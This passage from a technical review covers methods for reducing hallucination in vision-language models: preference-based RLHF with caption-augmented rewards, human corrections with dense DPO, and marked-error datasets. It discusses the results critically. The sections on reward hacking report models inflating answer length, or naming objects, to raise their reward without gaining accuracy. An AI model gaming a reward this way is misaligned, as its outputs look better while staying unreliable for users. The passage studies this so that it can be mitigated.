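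The workers also received worked examples. In one, a user asks what a cat gains from its sleeping place. The first answer says that the cat's front paws are tucked under its chest, when they are in front of it. The second answer has no errors. The explanation points out the mistake, but the paper wrongly labels the first answer as the one with fewer hallucinations, possibly because of a misprint. The example shows that the errors workers had to notice could be very small. They were paid 30 cents a judgement, and the whole set cost about $3,000.

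The price was low partly because workers only had to pick the better answer, not mark the wrong words as they do for the corrections covered in the next section. The training data recorded which answer won each pair but not why, so it lost the distinction between the two questions. A single reward model learned from all the pairs. Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty but left that for later work.

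### Training on the choices

The reward model began as a copy of LLaVA-SFT+ and learned to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. The reinforcement learning stage used 72,000 prompts: 50,000 from the LLaVA conversations, 12,000 from A-OKVQA and 10,000 from VQAv2. Sun and colleagues kept only the first question from each LLaVA conversation, because the later turns contained earlier GPT-4 answers that might include hallucinations.

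They used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each step works as follows:

1. The model being trained answers a batch of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model (with $\beta = 0.1$) reduces the reward.
3. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come.
4. Tokens that led to more reward than predicted become more likely, and tokens that led to less become less likely.

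The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is called the advantage. With the settings that Sun and colleagues chose, the advantage of token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = G_i - V(x, y_{<i})$$

where $G_i$ is the reward that followed from that token onwards and $V$ is the value model's prediction. PPO then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\omega_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\omega_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

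Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer, before the update, and "clip" keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a token with a positive advantage more likely stops increasing the objective once the token is 20% more likely than under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. This prevents one batch of scores from changing the model too much.

Training took about 500 steps. It needed four networks at once (the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value model), so Sun and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters.

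### Reward hacking

In preliminary experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the answers it scored. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with the same weak connection between image and text. If the fine-tuned model mistakes a shadow for a dog, a reward model built from it is likely to accept an answer that mentions the dog.

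The model being trained also learned to write longer answers. Sun and colleagues concluded that it was raising its reward through length rather than accuracy, a form of reward hacking. The comparisons may have encouraged this, since the more helpful of two equally honest answers is often the one with more information.

Developers of text models had dealt with reward hacking by repeatedly collecting new human judgements as the model changed. Sun and colleagues instead gave the reward model more information, because collecting new judgements is expensive and might not help a reward model that perceives images poorly.

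### Captions, known answers and a charge for length

Factually Augmented RLHF adds text about the image to the reward model's input. For most questions, the text was five human-written captions of the image. For A-OKVQA questions, it was three human-written explanations of the correct answer. If an answer mentions a dog and all five captions describe an empty street, the reward model can detect the conflict from the text alone.

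The reward model learned from the same 10,000 choices as before, now with the extra text, and it also received such text when scoring answers during reinforcement learning. The model being trained wasn't given the captions, so the finished model doesn't need them. However, the method needs training images that people have already captioned, and it can't check details that no caption mentions.

*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) uses a related method that scores answers about a video against a detailed caption instead of the video itself.

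Sun and colleagues also added some simple rules to the reward. An answer to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question earned 2 points if it was correct and none if it was wrong. An incomplete answer lost 8 points. The last rule depended on length:

$$r_{\text{length}} = \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens in the answer}}{896}$$

The maximum answer length was 896 tokens, and $\lambda$ depended on the type of question: $-10$ for general questions, $-40$ for detailed descriptions and $+2.5$ for complex reasoning. An extra 100 tokens therefore lowered the score of a general answer by about 1.1 points and a description by 4.5 points, but raised the score of a reasoning answer by 0.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 4.5 points means a 99% chance of being preferred, so padding a description carried a heavy penalty.

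### Preference scores rose first

Sun and colleagues compared the 7B versions on fit with human preferences (LLaVA-Bench), hallucination (MMHal-Bench and POPE) and general ability (MMBench, a set of 2,974 multiple-choice questions). Higher scores are better on all four benchmarks.

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
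| Plain RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Factually augmented RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Most of plain RLHF's gain on LLaVA-Bench came from the switch to a 13B reward model, which made no difference on either hallucination test. The MMHal-Bench score rose only in the augmented version. That version introduced the captions and the reward for correct options together, so we can't tell from this comparison which helped.

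Even the rise from 1.8 to 2.1 is weak evidence of less hallucination. In the detailed results, the share of answers containing a hallucination went from 67% before RLHF to 68% after the augmented version for the 7B model, and from 55% to 57% for the 13B model. The MMHal-Bench score also depends on how informative the answers are, so if it rises while the hallucination rate stays the same, the answers must have become more informative.

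These rates do not support Sun and colleagues' claim that their method "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs". Answers with hallucinations may have contained fewer errors each, which the rate does not measure. Plain RLHF may also have increased the rate before augmentation brought it back down, but the detailed results do not include plain RLHF.

Better fine-tuning data had a clearer effect. At 7B, the original LLaVA hallucinated in 76% of its answers and LLaVA-SFT+ in 67%. At 13B, the rate fell from 84% to 55%, although this exaggerates the improvement because Sun and colleagues picked questions that the original 13B model got wrong.

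One of the paper's examples shows that an answer can become more informative without becoming more reliable. Asked where a photograph was taken, LLaVA-SFT+ answered that it was at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF answered that it was in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and that a large sign gave the airport's name. Sun and colleagues present the second answer as more helpful. But their reference answer quotes the sign as "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and Houston has two large passenger airports, so the airport's name looks like a guess.

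The training helped with the question about the riderless motorcycle, where the earlier models had guessed a gender. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and did not contain enough information. But it then added that the rider could be a man, a woman or non-binary, which implied that there was a rider.

The F1 score on POPE fell from 82.7 to 81.5, mostly because the model became more cautious. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%. It missed more objects that were present and invented fewer that were not, and its average accuracy barely changed (83.1% before and 82.9% after). F1 fell more than accuracy because it does not count correct "no" answers.

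The gain on LLaVA-Bench was also uneven. At 7B, LLaVA-RLHF scored a little over 4 points higher than LLaVA-SFT+ on both conversation and detailed description, but 14.5 points higher on complex reasoning (109.5 against 95.0). The reward favoured longer answers only for complex reasoning questions. If GPT-4, the judge, also favours longer answers, some of this gain may come from length.

### General ability and data filtering

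The effect on general ability differed between the two model sizes. At 7B, MMBench accuracy fell from 52.1% to 51.4%, and accuracy on its logical reasoning questions fell from 28.3% to 24.2%. At 13B, overall accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.1%. Sun and colleagues compare the loss at 7B to the "alignment tax" seen in text models, where preference training weakens some of a small model's other abilities. They expect larger models to avoid this loss. Results from two sizes are weak evidence for that, especially as the 13B model also received images at a higher resolution.

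Plain RLHF hurt the 7B model more, lowering its MMBench score to 48.9%. The augmented version recovered most of the loss, perhaps because it directly rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice questions, the format MMBench uses.

Sun and colleagues also used the augmented reward model in their failed attempt to filter LLaVA's fine-tuning data. The filtering did little for preference fit or general ability either. LLaVA-Bench scores stayed between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 without filtering, and MMBench scores hardly changed. A reward model that can't reliably detect hallucinations during training is unlikely to filter them well.

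A later reward model may do better. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that low scores from their model often indicated hallucinations, empty answers or text that did not match the image. They show examples of bad data identified this way but do not retrain a model on the cleaned data, so their result does not contradict the earlier failure.

### Length bias in later reward models

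*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment on text-only chat models in which a reward based only on answer length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. It adds that nobody had tested whether length inflates quality scores in the same way for vision-language models.

Zang and colleagues had come close to such a test. When they trained their reward model, they removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. They also trained a version without this restriction, then used each version to train a chat model with PPO. Without the restriction, the average answer grew from 274 to 361 tokens, and scores rose on all four open-ended benchmarks, including from 74.6 to 76.2 on WildVision. Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to judge models that favour long answers even when the extra detail is unnecessary. They kept the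 restriction, accepting lower scores for what they considered a better experience for users.

Preference datasets differ in how often they prefer the longer answer. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined three that used other methods of building pairs. The longer answer was preferred in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID. A reward model trained on POVID could therefore learn to score shorter answers higher.

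Balancing the lengths did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained reward models on the text alone, and these stayed accurate even on test pairs with balanced lengths, so they must have relied on other patterns in the wording. In POVID, for instance, the rejected answers often contained descriptions unrelated to the question, because its makers made them by inserting hallucinations into good answers.

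Ordinary multimodal reward models used these patterns too. Removing the images at test time lowered their accuracy by only 2.8 points on average. Their accuracy was 91.4% on pairs from their training dataset and 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. A reward model that makes little use of the image can penalise wording typical of hallucinations, but it cannot check a plausible claim.

Li and colleagues' remedy was to train a text-only reward model alongside the normal one and use it to find pairs that need the image. If the normal model's loss on a pair is $\mathcal{L}$ and the text-only model's loss is $\mathcal{L}_t$, the pair gets the weight

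$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

The weight is high when the text alone leads to the wrong choice and the image helps. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on the other datasets but fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, on the familiar one.

They also had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Without selection, the model scored 73.3 on LLaVA-Bench and 3.26 on a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge sees the image. Selecting with an ordinary reward model trained on POVID lowered the LLaVA-Bench score to 69.6 and raised the MMHal-Bench score to 3.43. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, plain RLHF improved preference fit and left the hallucination score unchanged. The choice of training pairs can evidently move the two outcomes in opposite directions.

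Correcting for length can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that, in text models, two ways of removing length bias also reduced agreement with human preferences and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some leading text reward models now penalise long answers too much. A fixed penalty per token, like the one in LLaVA-RLHF, carries the same risk, which may be why Sun and colleagues needed a different setting for each type of question.

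### Informative but wrong answers

A preference for longer answers may partly be a preference for more informative ones. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested models prompted to judge which of two answers about an image was better. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when people preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. In one example, a judge chose an answer that named a park, even though the same model, when asked directly, correctly said that the image did not show the name.

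The gap between those two figures is 59 points, compared with 33 points for longer and shorter answers. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs with answers of similar length, the gap for informativeness shrank to about 45 points, so a length penalty would leave most of this bias in place. A reward with the same bias would produce roughly what happened to LLaVA-RLHF, whose answers became more informative while its hallucination rate stayed flat.

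Giving these judges a caption did not help much. GPT-4o's overall accuracy went from 66.5% to 65.8% when it received a caption it had written itself. Such a caption adds no new information about the image. Sun and colleagues' captions came from people and could include things the reward model had missed, so this result does not count against their method.

Five short captions leave out many true details, and another experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that caption-based rewards could penalise answers for including them. When GPT-4o compared the two answers with its own reference answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong. On the other pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 80.7% because it rejected true details that the reference didn't mention. Accuracy improved on both kinds of pair when GPT-4o first corrected the errors in the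 two answers, merged the answers and used the result as its reference.

Known answers have been a more reliable source of extra information. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used automatic rewards, not human choices, to train Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. When the reward checked the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing, a larger model acting as judge classed 42.6% of the 2B model's answers as reward hacking. Matching keywords against a reference answer cut this to 25.5%. At 32B, the same change cut the rate from 18.3% to 11.9%, so some reward hacking remained even with the larger model and the better reward.

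Yao and colleagues then added a bonus for mentioning visual evidence, and a program again checked for it by matching keywords. Reward hacking increased slightly at every model size, because a model could earn the bonus by naming objects without describing them correctly. In a separate experiment on charts, a strong vision-language model checked the evidence instead, and the rate of reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. The two experiments used different tasks and checkers, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for this conclusion.

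## Correcting the wrong passages in an answer

Correcting an answer shows which words were wrong, information that is missing when a person only picks the better of two answers. For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite the false passages in a model's answers and leave everything else alone. After training on 1,400 corrected answers and on better fine-tuning data, the model hallucinated in 55.5% of its answers, down from 74.7%.

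Correcting the wrong passages in a model's output is an older idea than chat models. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), crowdworkers checked 9,000 machine-written captions and found errors in 5,150. Other workers then pointed out and corrected the mistakes in 4,174 of these. Some of these workers could find no error in a caption that an earlier worker had marked as faulty, so workers disagreed even about short captions.

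### Why rankings waste information

Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the true preference, such as preferring the answer that gives the right colour for a bus. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that tend to appear in the preferred answers but that people were not judging, such as certain favourite words. $Y_n$ is wording noise, the difference between two ways of saying the same thing. Nobody measures the three parts separately, but the split helps explain what a model can learn from a pair of answers.

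Suppose a photograph shows two men beside a blue bus. One answer reads "Two men are waiting by a red bus" and the other "A couple of people stand next to a bus, which is blue". An annotator prefers the second because of the colour. But the answers differ in almost every word, and the pair doesn't indicate that "blue" mattered and "a couple of people" did not. With enough pairs, random differences in wording average out, but a shallow bias remains because it favours the same superficial feature across many pairs. If the preferred answers are usually longer, more data only strengthens the model's tendency to write long answers.

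If the annotator corrects the first answer to "Two men are waiting by a blue bus", the original and corrected answers differ only in the word that was wrong.

A correction also supplies the right answer, which a ranking may not. If two answers both misread a clock, choosing the better one does not give the model the correct time.

Yu and colleagues say that their corrections exclude both shallow bias and wording noise. The claim about shallow bias is too strong, because the preferred answer is longer in about two thirds of RLHF-V's pairs. Annotators evidently added words more often than they removed them, and a model can learn that pattern too.

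### Collecting the corrections

The 1,400 prompts came from an existing fine-tuning dataset and from a list of GPT-4-written requests for image descriptions. Muffin, a model that contains a 13-billion-parameter language model, answered them. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected passages, or about one correction every 24 words. The most common errors were about objects.

Each corrected answer and its original form a preference pair for DPO. Yin and colleagues list 5,700 pairs in the dataset, about four times as many as the original experiments used.

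### Giving the corrected words more weight

Ordinary DPO scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens. In a long answer with a small correction, most of that sum comes from tokens that nobody changed. Yu and colleagues therefore introduced dense DPO, which counts the corrected tokens more heavily. Let $U$ be the unchanged tokens of an answer and $C$ the tokens in the corrected passages. The score of the answer under a model $\pi$ is

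$$s_\pi(y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in U} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i \in C} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|$$

The weight $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and Yu and colleagues set it to 5. Dividing by $N$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so an answer cannot score higher just by being longer. The rest of the method is the same as DPO, with the score under the model in training minus the score under the reference model in place of the log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$. The loss again falls as the gap between the two answers grows.

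If an answer has 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrected tokens carry $4/64$, or about 6%, of the score with equal weights. Setting $\gamma = 5$ raises this to $20/80$, or 25%.

These shares make ordinary DPO look worse than it is. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. The answers are identical up to the first correction, so the tokens before it contribute equally to both scores and cancel. Tokens after a correction follow slightly different text, so they cancel only in part. Ordinary DPO on corrected answers therefore already concentrates on the region around the errors, and the extra weight should add only a little.

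Training took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. Yu and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters in seven passes through the data, with $\beta = 0.5$.

### What the corrections changed

*RLHF-V* reports in its abstract that the method reduced the hallucination rate by 34.8%. This figure is the relative fall in the share of MHumanEval answers with an object error, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any hallucination fell by about a quarter, and more than half of the answers still contained a hallucination.

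The improvement was much bigger on Object HalBench, which covers only common objects in long descriptions. The share of descriptions that named an object that wasn't in the image fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%, and the share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 24.5% to 7.5%.

The corrections account for only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on VQAv2 and stopped cropping the training images. They retrained the model without some of these parts and repeated the human evaluation. The table gives the percentage of MHumanEval's 146 answers that contained each type of error.

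| Training | Object | Position | Number | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| With corrections, ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| With corrections, dense DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Fine-tuning on VQAv2 accounts for half of the 19.2-point overall improvement. It mainly reduced errors about numbers, perhaps because VQAv2 contains many counting questions. Object errors fell only after the model learned from the corrections.

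Dense DPO beat ordinary DPO by 2 points, or 3 answers out of 146. A difference this small could easily be chance. Dense DPO made fewer position errors but more number errors, and the two methods tied on objects. The corrections mattered much more than dense DPO's special weighting.

Cropping the images during training raised the overall error rate from 55.5% to 59.6%, mostly because position errors increased, but object errors fell to 18.5%. If cropping teaches models to report objects that are out of the frame, one would expect object errors to rise.

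The model's fit to human preferences hardly changed overall. On LLaVA-Bench, its conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4's rating of the model's informativeness rose from 33.4 to 40.0. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became more trustworthy without becoming less helpful, which seems fair on balance, although two of the three LLaVA-Bench scores fell. LLaVA-RLHF showed roughly the reverse pattern, in that its preference scores rose but its hallucination rate hardly changed.

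RLHF-V's low object error rate may come partly from mentioning fewer objects. GPT-4V's answers mentioned 2.1 times as many, yet the two models had similar shares of answers with an object error. GPT-4V's errors were also more concentrated. Three quarters of its hallucinations were in 45.6% of its faulty answers, compared with 64.6% for RLHF-V, which is why GPT-4V had fewer faulty answers overall.

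Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long descriptions from GPT-4V to make it more descriptive. It named more objects, but the share of answers with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. The overall error rate rose to 75.3%, where Muffin had started, so the training had in effect undone the corrections. This fits the imitation account of hallucination, since GPT-4V received images at a much higher resolution.

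Human corrections carry some of the same risk, since annotators can also see details that the model cannot detect. But a corrected answer keeps most of the model's wording and its level of detail, whereas a GPT-4V description replaces both.

### Corrections compared with rankings

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues also trained their model on 2,200 of the human rankings from LLaVA-RLHF that concerned hallucination. With only 200 corrections, the model reached about the same hallucination rate as with all 2,200 rankings, and the rate kept falling as they added more corrections.

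A difference this large is impressive, but the comparison changed both the type of feedback and the model that wrote the answers. The corrections were to answers from Muffin, the model being trained. The rankings compared answers from a different model, LLaVA-SFT+, so some of Muffin's typical mistakes may never have appeared in them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), which a later section discusses, argues that training on a model's own answers is the key to making DPO work against hallucination.

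Reusing the corrections on LLaVA also suggests that they work best on the model whose mistakes they correct. In relative terms, LLaVA's number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% and its share of answers with a hallucination fell by only 5.9%, while Muffin's share had fallen by 25.7%. This makes corrections expensive to keep up to date. Yu and colleagues got good results from a stronger base model, OmniLMM-12B, for which only 4.5% of the objects it mentioned on Object HalBench were wrong, but they give no figure for that model before training.

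*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compares datasets somewhat more fairly. It trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three sources: RLHF-V's human corrections, GPT-4V's judgements in VLFeedback, and POVID's planted errors. The human corrections did best, and the other two were about equal. However, every version scored below the original model on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities. An earlier study had found gains on the same test with the weaker LLaVA 1.5, so corrections may help newer models less than older ones.

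### Objects that the scene suggests

Models often mention a person when describing an image of a street, whether or not anyone is there. Yu and colleagues call this over-generalization and tested for it in four kinds of scene: living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets. For each scene, they took the ten most common objects and compared how often a model wrongly mentioned them in that scene with how often it did so across all images.

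In living rooms, GPT-4V's hallucination rate rose from 8.2% to 19.4%, while RLHF-V's rose from 5.5% to 8.0%. Averaged over the four scenes, the increase was 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V, 5.0 for GPT-4V, 5.2 for LLaVA-RLHF and 9.2 for LLaVA 1.5. Yu and colleagues conclude that corrections teach a model the limits of reasonable generalization.

The size of the increase depends on the starting rate, though, and RLHF-V started much lower than the other open models. Its average rate rose by about 43%, from 3.9% to 5.6%, and LLaVA 1.5's rose by about 42%, from 21.8% to 31.0%. GPT-4V's nearly doubled. RLHF-V therefore looks more robust than GPT-4V here, but compared with LLaVA 1.5 it seems to hallucinate less everywhere while being no less affected by the scene.

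### Marking errors without rewriting them

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, used a simpler form of feedback. Their annotators marked the false passages but did not correct them. The resulting dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP wrote of 4,000 COCO images, four per image.

Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% on a training course, sorted the passages of each description into categories:

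- **Accurate:** the objects exist, and what the text says about them is true.
- **Inaccurate:** an object is missing from the image, or a description or conclusion is wrong.
- **Analysis:** an interpretation that the image cannot settle, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life.
- **Unsure:** a last resort for passages that fit none of the others.

Unmarked words counted as accurate. This saved time, but any error an annotator overlooked went into the data as a true statement.

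Marked descriptions do not come in pairs, so Gunjal and colleagues changed the DPO loss to work on single passages. For a passage $z$, let $\rho_\theta(z)$ be the log-ratio of that passage given the image, the prompt and all the text before it. Their fine-grained DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta k)\big], \qquad k = \begin{cases} \rho_\theta(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is accurate} \\ -\rho_\theta(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

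They used $\beta = 0.5$. Before training, the log-ratio of every passage is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes a false passage a quarter as likely as before, its log-ratio is about $-1.39$, $\beta k$ is about 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.41. Each true passage has its own term, unlike in ordinary DPO, and that term gets smaller only if the passage becomes more likely.

People then judged the trained model's descriptions of 50 new images by the share of words that were inaccurate, excluding analysis. With the most predictable output setting, fine-grained DPO reduced InstructBLIP's rate from 29% to 17%, which is the paper's headline 41% reduction. With random sampling, the rate after training was 25%. These percentages are not comparable with RLHF-V's, which measure the share of whole answers with at least one error.

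The 41% reduction depended on ignoring analysis in training. When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as an error, the hallucination rate was 30%, no better than before, and with random sampling it reached 42%. They suspect that this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, so a model that avoids that sentence keeps writing after it has covered what it can describe accurately.

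#### Choosing among many descriptions

The same annotations can train a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues trained InstructBLIP to classify each sentence as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. They used the resulting reward model for rejection sampling, also called best-of-$n$, rather than reinforcement learning. The original model wrote many descriptions of an image, and the reward model picked the one with the lowest predicted risk of hallucination.

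Choosing the best of 16 descriptions cut the share of inaccurate words from 29% to 18%, and choosing the best of 64 cut it to 13%. In the worst of 64, 47% of the words were inaccurate. The same model can evidently write both very accurate and very inaccurate descriptions of one image, and much of the benefit comes from identifying the accurate ones.

The reward model has a separate class for analysis because an earlier version with only two classes gave very high scores to opinions and interpretations, which are easy to recognise as free of factual errors. Selecting by those scores would have favoured descriptions with fewer facts.

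Rejection sampling also worked on models that had not supplied the training data, so marks on one model's errors can help to catch another's. Choosing the best of 16 descriptions reduced LLaVA's share of inaccurate words from 19.5% to 16.6%, a reduction of 15%. For mPLUG-Owl, another open model, the share fell from 52.4% to 29.3%, a reduction of 44%, although the paper's abstract gives 57%. However, the model has to write 16 or 64 descriptions for each request, which Gunjal and colleagues consider too slow for practical use.

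They also noticed that the descriptions became slightly more generic, and suggest that later work also reward informativeness. Their experiments did not measure how well the descriptions matched users' preferences, so it is unclear whether users would like the safer ones.

#### Is the rewriting worth the effort?

Yu and colleagues criticise M-HalDetect because its marks identify what was wrong in an answer without showing what would have been right. Nobody has compared marking errors with correcting them on the same model and the same answers, but a recent experiment is relevant to the comparison.

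*Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) had GPT-5.2 rewrite captions of aerial photographs without seeing the photographs. The hallucinated words were already correctly marked. The share of captions that named an absent object fell from 47.9% to 5.8%, so a language model can remove most errors once they have been found. But without the image it can't know what was really there, so it can delete a false object or make the wording vaguer, and neither counts as an error under CHAIR. Marking errors may be enough to teach a model not to make things up, but someone who has looked at the image still has to supply the correct details, such as the colour of a bus.

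*Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) extends the marking of hallucinated passages to video captions. Two models each wrote one-sentence captions for the same 2,000 videos, and annotators marked the hallucinated passages in the resulting 4,000 captions. The paper's error detector, however, was trained on captions into which a language model had inserted mistakes.

### Corrections that also add detail

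Since 2025, several teams have asked people to add what a description leaves out as well as correct its errors, which changes what the model learns.

The largest of these datasets comes from Meta's *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which a model captioned 265,000 videos and people were asked to remove, correct and add information. Fine-tuning the captioning model on the results raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 71.1% on AuroraCap, a test of detailed video captions, and from 65.1% to 79.4% on VCG Diverse, but barely changed it on a third test. The two improvements are large, but the tests measure completeness as well as truth. The paper also has no comparison with a model trained on the uncorrected captions of the same videos, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the human editing.

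*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how many of the objects in an image a model mentions and how many of its mentions are correct. GPT-4o wrote captions for 6,500 COCO images. Human experts first removed or revised the hallucinations, then added missing details until each caption covered at least 80% of the objects. After fine-tuning on these captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned 62.2% of the objects in test images, up from 48.4%, but the share of its object mentions that were correct fell from 81.1% to 78.2%. Qwen2-VL-7B also mentioned more of the objects after fine-tuning, while its share of correct mentions fell from 83.7% to 80.0%.

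The models hallucinated more objects after training on captions that experts had cleaned of hallucinations. The imitation account predicts this, since the experts could see more than the models could. But LLaVA's descriptions of attributes became more accurate, and its captions supported correct answers to about twice as many questions about relations between objects.

Adding DPO lowered LLaVA's share of correct object mentions further, to 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues had better results with reinforcement learning in which the model revises its own caption. The reward rises when the revision adds something true or removes something false, and falls when it does the opposite. When they dropped the penalty for bad revisions, Qwen2-VL's share of correct object mentions fell from 80.2% to 77.5%.

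### Experts who explain what to fix

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts explain each correction and left the rewriting to a model. The experts, who came from film, game design and similar fields, first labelled features of a video that are easy to miss, such as camera shake, and a model (usually Gemini 2.5 Pro) drafted captions from these labels. An expert then wrote a critique covering what was wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model revised the caption. The expert adjusted the critique until the caption was right. One round was enough in 95% of cases.

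This produced about 20,000 sets of draft, critique and corrected caption for about 4,000 videos, with separate captions for the subject, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera. Each video took 15 minutes, the same as having crowdworkers write captions from scratch, but the captions totalled 405 words instead of 110. The base pay was $30 for 50 captions, or 60 cents each, plus a separate fee for a reviewer. That is at least twice the price of a choice in LLaVA-RLHF, and it leaves out the biggest cost, one and a half to three months of paid training for each new annotator.

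Plain editing by less specialised workers left more errors. Cen and colleagues found that the human-edited captions from *Perception Encoder* contained typos and that their few spatial details were often wrong. One caption, for example, confused a person's left hand with the right.

They also tested dense DPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model than Muffin. They trained it by three methods, first on the corrected captions, with the drafts as rejected answers where the method needed them. They then added two tasks: writing the expert's critique and judging whether a caption was a draft or a corrected version. The table shows BLEU-4 scores, which measure how many short runs of words a caption shares with the expert-approved one. The model scored 3.7 before training.

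| Method | Corrected captions only | With critiques and judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Dense DPO | 8.8 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.0 | 18.2 |

Dense DPO again did no better than ordinary DPO, and both scored lower on BLEU-4 than simple imitation of the corrected captions. This seems to be only weak evidence against the argument that models need to see wrong answers to learn from them. BLEU-4 favours imitation because it rewards matching the wording of the approved captions, and it does not count hallucinations. Most of the drafts also came from another model, so DPO was teaching Qwen3-VL to avoid mistakes it might not have made.

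*onPanda* (2026) describes an annotation tool aimed at this last problem. The annotator corrects individual tokens to make the model continue differently, so most of the finished answer still comes from the model. The accompanying dataset contains 7,491 annotation sessions about images, mostly in Chinese.

The critiques made a bigger difference than the choice of training method. When Cen and colleagues tested whether the models could tell corrected captions from drafts, those trained only on captions scored between 50% and 51%, no better than guessing. With critiques and judgements added to the training data, ordinary DPO reached 80.8% and supervised fine-tuning reached 89.8%. The judgements directly trained the models for this test, so they probably explain much of the gain.

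Flawed critiques removed most of the benefit. Cen and colleagues used language models to introduce controlled flaws into the experts' critiques, then repeated the fine-tuning. The BLEU-4 score fell from 18.2 to 12.1 when the critiques contained false claims, to 12.5 when they left out a needed correction, and to 13.4 when they named the error without giving the fix. Critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after watching the videos gave a score of 12.7, barely more than the 12.0 from training on corrected captions without critiques. Even the experts' critiques gave only 14.8 before a second person checked them.

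## Ranking several answers and explaining the ranking

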